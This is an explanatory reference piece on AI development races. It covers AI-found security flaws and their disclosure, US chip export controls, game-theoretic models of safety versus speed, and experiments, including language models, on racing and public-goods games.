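A flagged flaw protects nobody until someone confirms it, writes a fix and persuades users to install it. Anthropic gave figures for Project Glasswing's open-source scans:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, from those rated high or critical | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
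| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |

By October, the model scans had produced over 29,000 candidate flaws, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. Six independent security firms did most of the reviewing. Nine in ten of the candidates they examined were real flaws, so the unreviewed ones probably include thousands more. More scanning by the leading developer would mainly have added to the candidates awaiting review.

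Checking reports is closer to a summation good, since each reviewer can take a different one. A lagging developer whose model finds nothing new could still contribute by paying for reviewers. Machine-checked proofs reduce this work, but not every finding comes with one. Anthropic's researchers needed nearly a month to confirm another cryptographic result that Claude had found in a week.

No AI developer controls all the people who must install software fixes. Publishing a fix can even leave users who are slow to install it worse off for a while, because attackers can study it to find the flaw. In an August 2026 letter, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks and called for collective action (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

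Replacing cryptography is harder still, because both ends of a connection have to support the new method. If 80% of organisations have switched and any two are equally likely to communicate, only 64% of connections between them are protected. Each connection remains unprotected until the slower organisation switches, as in a weakest-link good. The leader can supply the new method and switch its own systems, but its wealth gives it little power to make others switch.

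### Keeping a dangerous finding secret

HAWK was safe to discuss in public because nobody used it. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed a more difficult case in a joint statement on December 5, 2026. While testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. NIST's new post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

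Anthropic and OpenAI had duplicated each other's work, as nearly equal developers may. The duplication also made the weaknesses they found harder to keep secret. Both companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, but withholding is a weakest-link task because it protects the public only if everyone else who finds the weaknesses also keeps quiet and refrains from using them.

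Suppose three developers know of a weakness. Two each have a 95% chance of keeping it secret, and the third has a 50% chance. If these chances are independent, there is a 45% chance that all three keep the secret. Perfect security at the two careful developers would raise this only to 50%, while raising the third developer's chance to 95% would raise it to 86%.

A gap in capability has a different effect here from a gap in wealth. A laggard whose models can't find the weakness has no secret to leak, so a wide capability gap makes withholding easier until the laggard catches up or steals the finding. The gap among the leading American developers was evidently too small to have this effect. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Google had also made faster progress than expected on the mathematics involved, though less than Anthropic and OpenAI.

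### Whether to slow the research

According to VandeHei, the Trump administration asked the developers to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the findings. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government systems, also publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that British and Australian agencies joined the call. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

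Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI laboratories, so slowing legitimate research would delay defenders without stopping their adversaries. The joint statement cites her argument and adds that early discovery gives defenders time to act. Both companies have a commercial interest in continuing their research, and Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

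Much of the disagreement is about how soon an adversary would find the same flaw on its own, and how likely the adversary is to steal the leader's finding. Suppose replacing a flawed system takes 18 months from the day the leader finds the flaw. The leader can do the research now, or postpone it by 6 months and use the time to improve its security. If the leader starts now and the theft succeeds, the adversary has the flaw after 3 months. The table shows how many months the public is exposed, assuming postponement prevents the theft.

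| Adversary finds the flaw alone after | Research now, no theft | Research now, theft | Research postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 | 15 | 12 |
| 24 months | 0 | 15 | 0 |

When an adversary is 12 months behind, postponing the research reduces the expected exposure only if the chance of theft is above two thirds. When the adversary is 24 months behind, postponing has no downside, so even a small chance of theft justifies it. A wider capability gap therefore strengthens the case for a pause and weakens Goldwasser's argument.

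The benefit of further research also depends on what the developers study. Once governments know that a system needs replacing, finding another weakness in it adds little to the case for replacement and gives a thief more to steal. Finding a weakness in the proposed replacement is far more useful. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks there could not be a better time for AI to become good at testing cryptography, because the world is still moving to new methods.

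Anthropic published some research of this kind on November 30, in papers on the mathematics behind two post-quantum encryption standards. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the results weaken that mathematics only slightly and that the company sees no real-world risk to today's security. A pause limited to older systems would allow such work, though developers might struggle to improve a model's skill at testing new cryptography without also improving its skill at breaking the old.

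## Chip controls and compute subsidies that change the gap

A country that fears a rival will catch up can slow its own research or try to slow the rival. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips in order to limit the compute available to Chinese developers. Those developers could still rent such chips in data centres outside China.

A US rule in force since November 19, 2026 also restricts renting. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that chip suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100s. Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to obtain a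 licence. John Moolenaar, chairman of the congressional Select Committee on the CCP, says in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule will help protect America's lead in AI.

The Chinese developer Moonshot usually puts out a major release every 6 months. It expects the interval to be 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources. A longer interval widens the average capability gap even if each new model is as competitive at release as the last. If every Moonshot release were 4 months behind the best model, the company would be 7 months behind on average with a 6-month interval and 10 months behind with a 12-month one.

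Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months. But Chinese developers can also gain capability by distilling American models, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip* (2026) reports that this could make the chip controls less effective. The controls may therefore widen the gap in compute more than the gap in capability.

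### Why neutrality fails in a race

The neutrality result from the contribution game does not apply to chip controls, because compute also raises a developer's chance of winning the race, and most of a developer's safety work protects only its own systems. If the laggard loses compute and does less safety work, its systems become more dangerous, and the leader cannot correct that by doing more safety work on its own systems.

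Neutrality can hold even when developers compete for a prize. Suppose all safety work went into a common pool, and each developer's payoff was its chance of winning times the size of the pool. At both 12:12 and 14:10, each developer would put 6 units into speed and the rest into the pool, so total safety and the odds of winning would stay the same. Neutrality fails when each system's safety depends on its own developer.

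Chip controls also differ from a transfer because they can reduce total compute. Suppliers may sell the blocked chips to someone else, but they might not sell all of them to the leader.

### How compute becomes performance and safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model how the price of compute affects a race. Each developer buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance, X<sub>p</sub>, and safety, X<sub>s</sub>. These produce a level of performance, p, and a level of safety, s:

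p = B × X<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup>

s = A × X<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup> × p<sup>−θ</sup>

A and B measure how productive the developer is at safety and at performance. The exponents α and β measure how fast safety and performance grow with compute. Theta (θ) measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. It could be close to zero or negative for a product such as a self-driving car, which customers will not buy unless it is safe.

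A developer's level of safety, s, is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster. If s is 9, the odds are nine to one, so its chance of avoiding a disaster is 90%. In general, the chance is s/(1 + s).

A developer's chance of winning, q, is its own performance divided by the total performance of all developers. If the leader's performance is 3 and the laggard's is 1, the leader has a 75% chance of winning. The winner gets a prize worth 1 unless a disaster happens, in which case nobody gets the prize and each developer loses an amount d.

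Jensen and colleagues use two rules for how disasters arise. Under the first, any developer can cause one, so the chance of avoiding disaster, σ, is the product of all the developers' individual chances. With two developers at 90% each, σ is 81%. A developer's expected payoff is then:

σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X<sub>p</sub> + X<sub>s</sub>)

Under the second rule, only the winner can cause a disaster. The overall chance of avoiding one is therefore the average of the developers' individual chances, weighted by each developer's probability of winning. If two developers each have a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, the overall chance is also 90%.

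The equations have no simple general solution, so Jensen and colleagues calculated the equilibrium for many combinations of values and looked for patterns. They describe their four main results as robust observations about the model rather than mathematical proofs. The first two hold under both disaster rules, but the other two depend on which rule applies.

### When more expensive compute helps

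The first result is that when identical developers pay the same price for compute, raising that price makes disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

Doubling both uses of compute shows why. The extra safety compute multiplies s by 2<sup>α</sup>, but the better-performing system is harder to make safe, which divides s by 2<sup>θβ</sup>. If α and β are both 0.5, as in the paper's example, the two effects cancel at θ = 1. At θ = 2, the doubling lowers the odds against a disaster from 10 to 1 to about 7 to 1, so a developer's chance of causing one rises from 9% to 12%. At θ = 0.5, the odds improve to about 12 to 1 and the chance falls below 8%.

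This result applies most directly to the race among Chinese developers, since the new rule makes compute scarcer for all of them. Whether they become safer depends on θ, which nobody has measured for frontier systems. Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on how safety grows with compute than on how performance does. Some alignment research, such as Anthropic's, also improves the product, which suggests safety and performance do not always conflict. But θ could be high for the most dangerous capabilities.

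### Helping one developer win

The second result is that a large enough subsidy to a single developer makes the probability of disaster arbitrarily small. Its rivals can then barely compete, so the developer no longer needs to concentrate on performance and can use its subsidised compute for safety.

A smaller subsidy can reduce safety. When Jensen and colleagues held one developer's price at 1 and gradually lowered the other's, safety fell at first unless θ was low. Safety rose towards certainty only as the lowered price approached zero.

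A simplified version of the model shows how a wider gap affects each developer. Each developer has a fixed amount of compute, and A, B, α, β and θ all equal 1. A developer's chance of avoiding disaster then equals the share of its compute that it spends on safety. Because θ equals α/β, only the ratio of the two developers' compute matters. In the table, the leader keeps 12 units while a chip control reduces the laggard's compute. In a disaster, the developers lose only the prize, so d is zero.

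| Compute, leader:laggard | Leader's system is safe | Laggard's system is safe | No disaster, if either can cause one | No disaster, if only the winner can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:12 | 67% | 67% | 44% | 67% |
| 12:6 | 72% | 62% | 45% | 68% |
| 12:4 | 75% | 60% | 45% | 70% |
| 12:1 | 84% | 55% | 46% | 79% |

As the gap widens, the leader becomes more careful and the laggard less careful. If either can cause a disaster, these changes almost cancel, and the chance of avoiding disaster never rises above 50%, however far behind the laggard falls. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the laggard's recklessness matters less as the gap widens, because the laggard rarely wins.

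The result changes if developers also fear the disaster itself. If d is 1, so that a disaster is as bad for each developer as winning is good, the chance of avoiding one under the first rule is 73% at 12:12, 77% at 12:4 and 87% at 12:1. The chance approaches 100% as the gap grows, because a laggard with almost no chance of winning has little reason to risk a disaster. This is why Jensen and colleagues state their second result only for cases where d is above zero.

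They add that it is not strictly true if developers value performance for its own sake. A leader that wants advanced AI sooner, even without a close rival, will not put all its spare compute into safety. This exception probably matters because AI developers sell their systems.

### Whether to help the more capable developer

Governments rarely offer subsidies large enough to end a race. The third result covers moderate subsidies when one developer is better at turning compute into performance and so has a higher B. A developer whose models already do much of its research would be in this position.

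In the paper's example, one developer is twice as productive as the other, and a subsidy halves the price of compute. When θ is moderately high, the safest policy is to subsidise only the more productive developer. Both developers are reluctant to spend on safety, and a longer lead relieves some of the pressure on the one that is ahead. When θ is very high, the safest policy is to subsidise neither, though subsidising only the more productive developer is still better than subsidising the other or both.

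When θ is low, the choice of which developer to subsidise depends on who can cause a disaster. Both developers would willingly spend on safety, but a subsidy to the more productive one widens the gap and leads the other to spend less on safety. If either developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the less productive one is therefore better. If only the winner can, subsidising the more productive one is better whenever θ is above −1.

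Chip controls against a laggard widen the gap, as a subsidy to the leader does. They also make compute scarcer, which helps when θ is high. When θ is low, both effects could do harm, because controls leave less compute for safety and increase the laggard's incentive to cut corners. The case for controls is therefore strongest if advanced AI is much harder to make safe than today's systems.

### Whether to help the more careful developer

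The fourth result supports subsidizing the more careful developer only when the difference in care is large. Jensen and colleagues treat a developer as more careful if it believes safety is hard to achieve, meaning it believes A is low. In their example, A is actually 10. One developer knows this, and the other believes A is higher, so it thinks safety is easier than it is.

If only the winner can cause a disaster, the subsidy should go to the first developer when the second is badly mistaken, but subsidising the second can be safer when it is only slightly mistaken. If either developer can cause a disaster, the more careful one isn't necessarily the better recipient, even when their beliefs differ greatly.

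A developer can also be more careful in the sense that it fears a disaster more, which the model represents with a higher d. Helping the more fearful developer often makes a disaster more likely. Its rival cuts corners in response to falling behind, and the more fearful developer may not be able to offset this with its own safety spending. If the subsidy goes to the less fearful developer, that developer feels less pressure to cut corners, and the more fearful one still refuses to sacrifice much safety to keep up.

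This complicates a common argument for supporting a safety-minded company or country, which is that the recipient is more careful than its rivals. Supporters also have to account for how the rivals will react, or show that the recipient will get so far ahead that their reaction no longer matters.

### How the size of the lead affects risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model with a simpler answer. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, and its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score always wins, and its project is safe with probability s. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

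When teams know each other's capability, the leader chooses the highest level of safety at which its rival won't try to overtake it. Let s be the leader's safety level, Δ its lead in capability, and e the enmity between the teams. The laggard could overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would give it an expected value of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows the leader a 40% chance of a safe outcome, and a lead of 0.4 allows 80%. A larger lead is always at least as safe.

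*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a longer lead can be more dangerous. In its model, two states race to deploy a powerful technology over many periods. In each period, a state can deploy the best version it can build, deploy a less capable version that it understands better, or wait and learn. A laggard has to use its riskiest version to have any chance of winning. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely. In one example, deploying at that level of performance has an 11% chance of disaster for the laggard but 1% for a state that has caught up.

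The laggard takes the gamble only if losing would be bad enough and its technology is good enough. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits, and deploying carries the 11% risk of disaster. If losing is half as bad as a disaster, deploying is worthwhile when the chance of winning exceeds 11%. If losing is only a fifth as bad, the chance must exceed 44%.

A laggard with no realistic chance of winning gives up, and the race is relatively safe. A laggard that is behind but still capable may risk a disaster to win when enmity is high, and the leader may then deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes one. Risk would then fall if the laggard caught up, or if it fell so far behind that it stopped trying.

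Chip controls could create the dangerous middle case, in which a developer is far enough behind to be desperate but not far enough to give up. A nine-month lag might have this effect. The United States and China are rivals, and distillation may help Chinese developers stay capable after they lose compute. The controls could also increase enmity, which in this model never lowers the risk of disaster and often raises it. Stafford and colleagues advise against a general policy of widening or narrowing gaps, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

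The two models disagree mainly because they differ on what a laggard can do. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, the laggard always loses, so its recklessness never harms anyone. In the later model, a laggard can deploy first and cause a disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that a race is more dangerous the more the eventual loser affects safety. A race is also usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance is more decisive, because cutting corners on safety then increases the chance of winning by more.

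A sizeable gap can also make an agreement possible. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A leader whose rival is close behind has less to offer, because the rival could soon make more of those discoveries alone. Controls that preserve a lead could therefore give the United States something to bargain with, but only if it is willing to share.

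### How the number of developers affects risk

Chip controls could also change how many developers remain in the race, since some may not survive a loss of compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves spending from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

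In the model, a firm can expect to gain from AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, each firm expects AGI to do it more harm than good, but races anyway. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different kind of model, and calls the conditions under which firms race at an expected loss the "suicide region".

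The number of firms also determines whether extra compute makes AGI safer. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. When there are few firms, it also makes AGI less likely to be catastrophic on arrival, because they can put resources into safety as well as speed, but when there are many, it makes catastrophe more likely. A general restriction on compute would therefore delay AGI regardless of the number of firms, but in a race between a few firms it would also make the eventual AGI more dangerous. The delay could still be worthwhile if governments or outside researchers used the time well.

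*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of developers. In its model, developers choose how tightly to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, and the developer with the loosest restrictions determines the risk of catastrophe, as in a weakest-link good. A single developer is safest and two are the worst case, but each competitor after the second makes the race less reckless.

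With more competitors, a small increase in strength is less likely to decide who wins. If the prize is small compared with the harm from a catastrophe, the pressure to loosen restrictions is roughly proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers. This is 0.25 for two developers, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. The ordering depends on the size of the prize, and three developers can be worse than two if they value winning more than avoiding a catastrophe.

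The two papers make different assumptions about whether safety uses up resources. In Polborn's model, restrictions use none directly, so adding a competitor doesn't leave anyone with fewer resources for safety. In the 2026 model, all firms draw on one pool of resources, and more of it goes to speed as the number of firms grows. The 2026 assumption better describes safety research that needs a lot of compute, while Polborn's fits decisions such as how much an AI agent may do without human approval.

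Polborn's model also gives little support for subsidising the most careful developer. All developers choose the same level of restriction in equilibrium, and the one most eager to win determines which levels are possible. Extra compute for a careful developer would change nothing unless it affected how much the most eager one wanted to win.

The effect of adding developers also depends on what they know about each other. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams always increases the danger if capabilities are public. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. But if each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race slightly safer when skill matters much more than risk-taking. When capabilities range from 0 to 4, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with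 two teams to 4.0% with five. Only teams with low capability cut corners on safety in this case, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be one of them.

### Waiting to learn from a rival

Race models usually assume that moving first is an advantage, but *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) includes a reason to move second. Two firms each decide whether to deploy a new AI system immediately or to test it privately and deploy later. A firm that deploys early learns whether its system is safe and can withdraw it if it is not. Because AI developers use similar methods, the other firm can also learn something about its own system from that deployment.

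Each firm wants the market share that comes from deploying first, but it also wants its rival to go first and reveal whether the systems are safe. Which motive dominates depends partly on how likely the systems are to be unsafe. When the risk is low, both firms may deploy too early. When it is higher, they may wait for each other even though their combined profits would be greater if both deployed. When it is very high, neither deploys early, with or without competition.

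Waiting to learn resembles free riding on a best-shot good, since one firm's experiment can inform both firms. A laggard that loses access to chips gets this information even if it didn't choose to wait. If Moonshot releases a model six months later than planned, it can first see what went wrong with the leader's model. A laggard that can't deploy first also puts less pressure on the leader to hurry.

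Distillation may weaken this benefit. Training on a rival's answers probably gives the two systems more of the same flaws. Choi and colleagues find that a race to deploy early becomes more likely as the systems' risks become more correlated. When the systems tend to be safe or unsafe together, a firm that waits is more likely to find its rival already established in the market with a safe product.

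The model assumes that withdrawing an unsafe system stops the harm. This is plausible for unreliable medical advice, but not for open-weight models or a permanent loss of human control. If the harm is irreversible, there may be no second period in which to apply the lessons of the first deployment.

### The case for and against concentrating compute

Several of these models support giving most of the compute to a few developers, or even one, because a dominant developer has less reason to cut corners on safety and a rival with no chance of winning has little reason to take risks. Dziuda recommends limiting the number of competitors and then giving those that remain enough support to pursue both capability and safety. Chip controls alone would not achieve this, because they restrict resources without ensuring that anyone spends more on safety.

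Concentration is safer in these models only if the dominant developer fears disaster, values safety more than extending its lead, and knows what is safe. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a developer that overestimates A will spend too little on safety even when it has no serious rival. With several developers, a competitor or its staff might notice the mistake, but none of these race models includes such a check.

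The models also mostly leave out what happens after someone wins. A lasting winner would have economic and political power that no competitor could limit. RAND contrasts the view that rivals will imitate the technology and erode an early lead in AGI, as happened with earlier inventions, with the view that the lead will become permanent. If rivals can catch up, concentrating compute eases the race only until they build their own systems. A permanent lead would ease the race for longer, but at the expense of competition.

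Choi and colleagues note that if hospitals, banks and other important organisations use the same few AI systems, one flaw could disrupt all of them at once. Limiting the number of developers may therefore reduce the risk from racing but increase the damage from a single mistake.

One proposal is to add a cautious public project to the race rather than remove developers from it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can make the race safer in some circumstances, because private firms respond to a slower, safer competitor by slowing down themselves. A company that could convincingly commit to caution would have the same effect, but rivals have more reason to doubt a company's promise when the company would profit by breaking it. Giving government compute to such a public project would then improve safety through the conditions attached to the compute, rather than by widening or narrowing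 a gap between developers.

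## Experiments on people who lead or fall behind

Some race models predict that a laggard with a real chance of winning will take risks that a leader would avoid. Experiments can test whether people do this when they play for money. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied pairs of players, each acting as a company racing to develop a technology.

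### The race game

In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so the average length is nine rounds. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players get 50 each. Players also earn points in each round:

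| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The winner may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. After a tie, both players face this risk. The risk is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair's group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds would face a 20% risk.

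These rules reward a small amount of risk. Two players who choose Safe in all nine rounds tie and get 59 points each. If one switches to Unsafe in a single round, that player wins the whole prize unless a setback occurs. Even when the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, one Unsafe round carries a risk of only 10%, so the player's expected payoff rises to about 99 points.

The rules also favour Unsafe for a player who is too far behind to catch up. The loser never faces the setback, so this player earns more by choosing Unsafe and risks nothing. A trailing player may therefore choose Unsafe without any special fear of falling behind.

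### What predicted Unsafe choices

The main regressions cover the 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round on. Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. The first was that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful, but they chose Unsafe about 56% of the time under both the 60% and the 90% maximum. The second was that players' general appetite for risk, measured by a gambling task before the race, would predict their choices, but it did not.

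Players with a 10% maximum chose Unsafe more often, at 64%. But the researchers added this group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 34% in the other two groups. The difference was not significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. Exploratory results like these are weaker evidence, because anyone who makes enough comparisons will find some that look significant by chance.

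The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had chosen it in the previous round. The coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002, where values below 0.05 usually count as significant). For a player whose own last choice was Safe, this would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. In the type of regression the researchers registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient falls to 0.282 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057).

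The evidence about falling behind is weaker. In one full version of the regression, which controls for the player's first choice in the race, the coefficient for each step of lead is −0.296 (p = 0.048). A one-step lead would therefore lower a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 43%. Without that control, the coefficient is −0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113).

Both figures apply only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients in the first version gives the effect of a lead after other moves:

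| Choices in the previous round | Coefficient for each step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.30 |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −0.08 |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +0.17 |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.21 |

After choosing Unsafe, players were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. In simpler regressions without these combinations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

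Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because the experiment did not assign anyone a lead. Players got ahead by choosing Unsafe more often than their rivals, so a player's position partly reflects a willingness to take risks.

The paper's title is therefore stronger than its evidence. The data fit the narrower conclusion that people in this game tended to answer a rival's Unsafe choice with one of their own. It is still unknown whether being behind makes players take more risks. A new experiment could test this by giving randomly chosen players a head start. The idea is plausible because in earlier contest experiments cited by Fernández Domingos and Han, people often took more risks when they were unlikely to win.

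### Unequal players and a shared good

A setback in the race game harms only the player who took the risk, so choosing Safe protects nobody else. The game therefore tests how people race but not how they contribute to a public good. Other experiments test contributions among players who differ in wealth, but they don't include a race.

Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, recruited 436 people online and put them in pairs. Each pair received 100 tokens in every round, and each player decided how many of their own tokens to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each contribution by the giver's productivity and split the result equally between them. With a productivity of 1.6, a contributed token returns 0.8 to each player. The giver loses 0.2 and the other player gains 0.8, so a selfish player playing only one round would contribute nothing.

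The table gives the results for the 203 pairs that finished. The surplus is a pair's earnings minus its tokens. The last column applies a formula from the paper to each treatment.

| Treatment | Tokens per round | Productivity | Share contributed | Surplus | Chance of another round needed for full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 72% | 43% | 25% |
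| Unequal wealth | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 49% | 29% | 75% |
| Unequal productivity | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 73% | 44% | 37% |
| Richer player more productive | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 74% | 55% | 23% |
| Richer player less productive | 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 46% | 23% | Impossible |

The formula compares what a player gains by keeping all its tokens now with what it loses if the other player then stops contributing. Let e be a player's tokens, r its productivity and δ the chance of another round. Full cooperation can last only if, for each player:

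δ × (other's r × other's e) / 2 ≥ (1 − own r / 2) × own e

With unequal wealth and equal productivity, the richer player gains 15 tokens by contributing nothing, but could lose the poorer player's contribution in the next round, which is worth 20 tokens to the richer player. This possible loss is enough to deter the richer player only if the chance of another round is at least 75%. In the experiment, pairs played 20 rounds for certain, and after that the chance of another round was 50%. A 50% chance is high enough for full cooperation in the three treatments where players contributed more than 70%, but not in the two where they contributed less than half.

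A gap in wealth alone therefore did harm. In the contribution game from the start of this reference, a 3:1 gap raises total safety, with the leader contributing half its wealth and the laggard nothing. At the same ratio, Hauser and colleagues found that the richer players contributed 47% of their tokens and the poorer ones 54%. Their result shows the importance of reciprocity, which the earlier model leaves out. A laggard with little to contribute can't put much pressure on the leader by withholding its contribution. The result does not refute the earlier model, whose players have different payoffs and meet only once.

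The wealth gap did no harm when the richer player was also more productive. These pairs contributed about as much as pairs with equal wealth and the same difference in productivity, and their surplus was larger because the more productive player had more of the tokens. When the richer player was less productive, that player contributed only 40% of its tokens and the poorer player contributed 63%.

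An AI developer's compute resembles the tokens, and its capability resembles productivity. These results are therefore more encouraging about a developer that leads in both than about one with a lot of compute but weaker models.

The main finding held up in a later experiment. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, ran the same five treatments with 550 students in Beijing, giving each pair 48 tokens. The surplus was again largest when the richer player was more productive. This also held in groups of four, although contributions there no longer differed much between treatments.

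Evidence on unequal wealth alone is less consistent. *Fairness views and cooperation under varying levels of economic inequality* (2023) describes it as mixed and cites one experiment in which contributions were significantly lower when inequality was strong. Xu (2023), in *The negative effects of inequality on Social Capital*, reviews a larger body of experiments and finds compelling evidence that inequality discourages cooperation.

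### Groups that must reach a target

Some public goods exist only if total contributions reach a threshold. A joint testing centre, for example, is no use until there is enough money to open it.

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, gave the members of a group unequal amounts of money and a fixed target to reach through successive contributions. If the group fell short, there was a 50% chance that its members would lose whatever they had left. Someone with 20 units left would therefore gain on average by paying less than 10 more if this secured the target, but each member would rather someone else paid. Tavoni and colleagues found that inequality made groups less likely to reach the target.

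Wang and colleagues found the same with 554 students in pairs. Each player received a reward of 20 tokens if the pair reached a target, which they could do by each contributing half of their tokens. Pairs with unequal wealth missed the target more often, even when the richer player was more productive, and they did especially badly in the early rounds. Three of the five treatments reuse data from an earlier experiment, *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations* (2023).

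Disagreement about fairness may explain this. Suppose the players have 36 and 12 tokens, are equally productive, and need to contribute 24 between them. They could contribute equal shares of their wealth, 18 and 6, or equal amounts, 12 each. If the richer player expects equal amounts and the poorer one expects equal shares, they contribute 12 and 6 and miss the target. The richer player could reach the target alone, but it would end the round with 32 tokens, fewer than the 36 it would keep if it contributed nothing and the pair failed.

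A wider gap in wealth can therefore do harm when a public good requires contributions to reach a threshold, even if it does none when the good grows with every contribution. Talking may help, since *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports that groups did better when members could share their feelings and expectations, though this had no effect on committed free riders.

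### Language models in the race game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the race game against copies of themselves. They compared the models' choices in the first five rounds with those of 340 people from the original experiment.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
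| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but the rival's last move predicted people's choices much better than it predicted the model's. People also varied more. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, all eleven appeared among people, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

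Claude Opus 5 responded far more sharply to risk than people did. It chose Unsafe in almost every round when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

Instructions also had a large effect on the models' choices. The researchers told some models how much appetite for risk their company's executive had. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's appetite for risk, measured before the race, had almost no relation to their choices.

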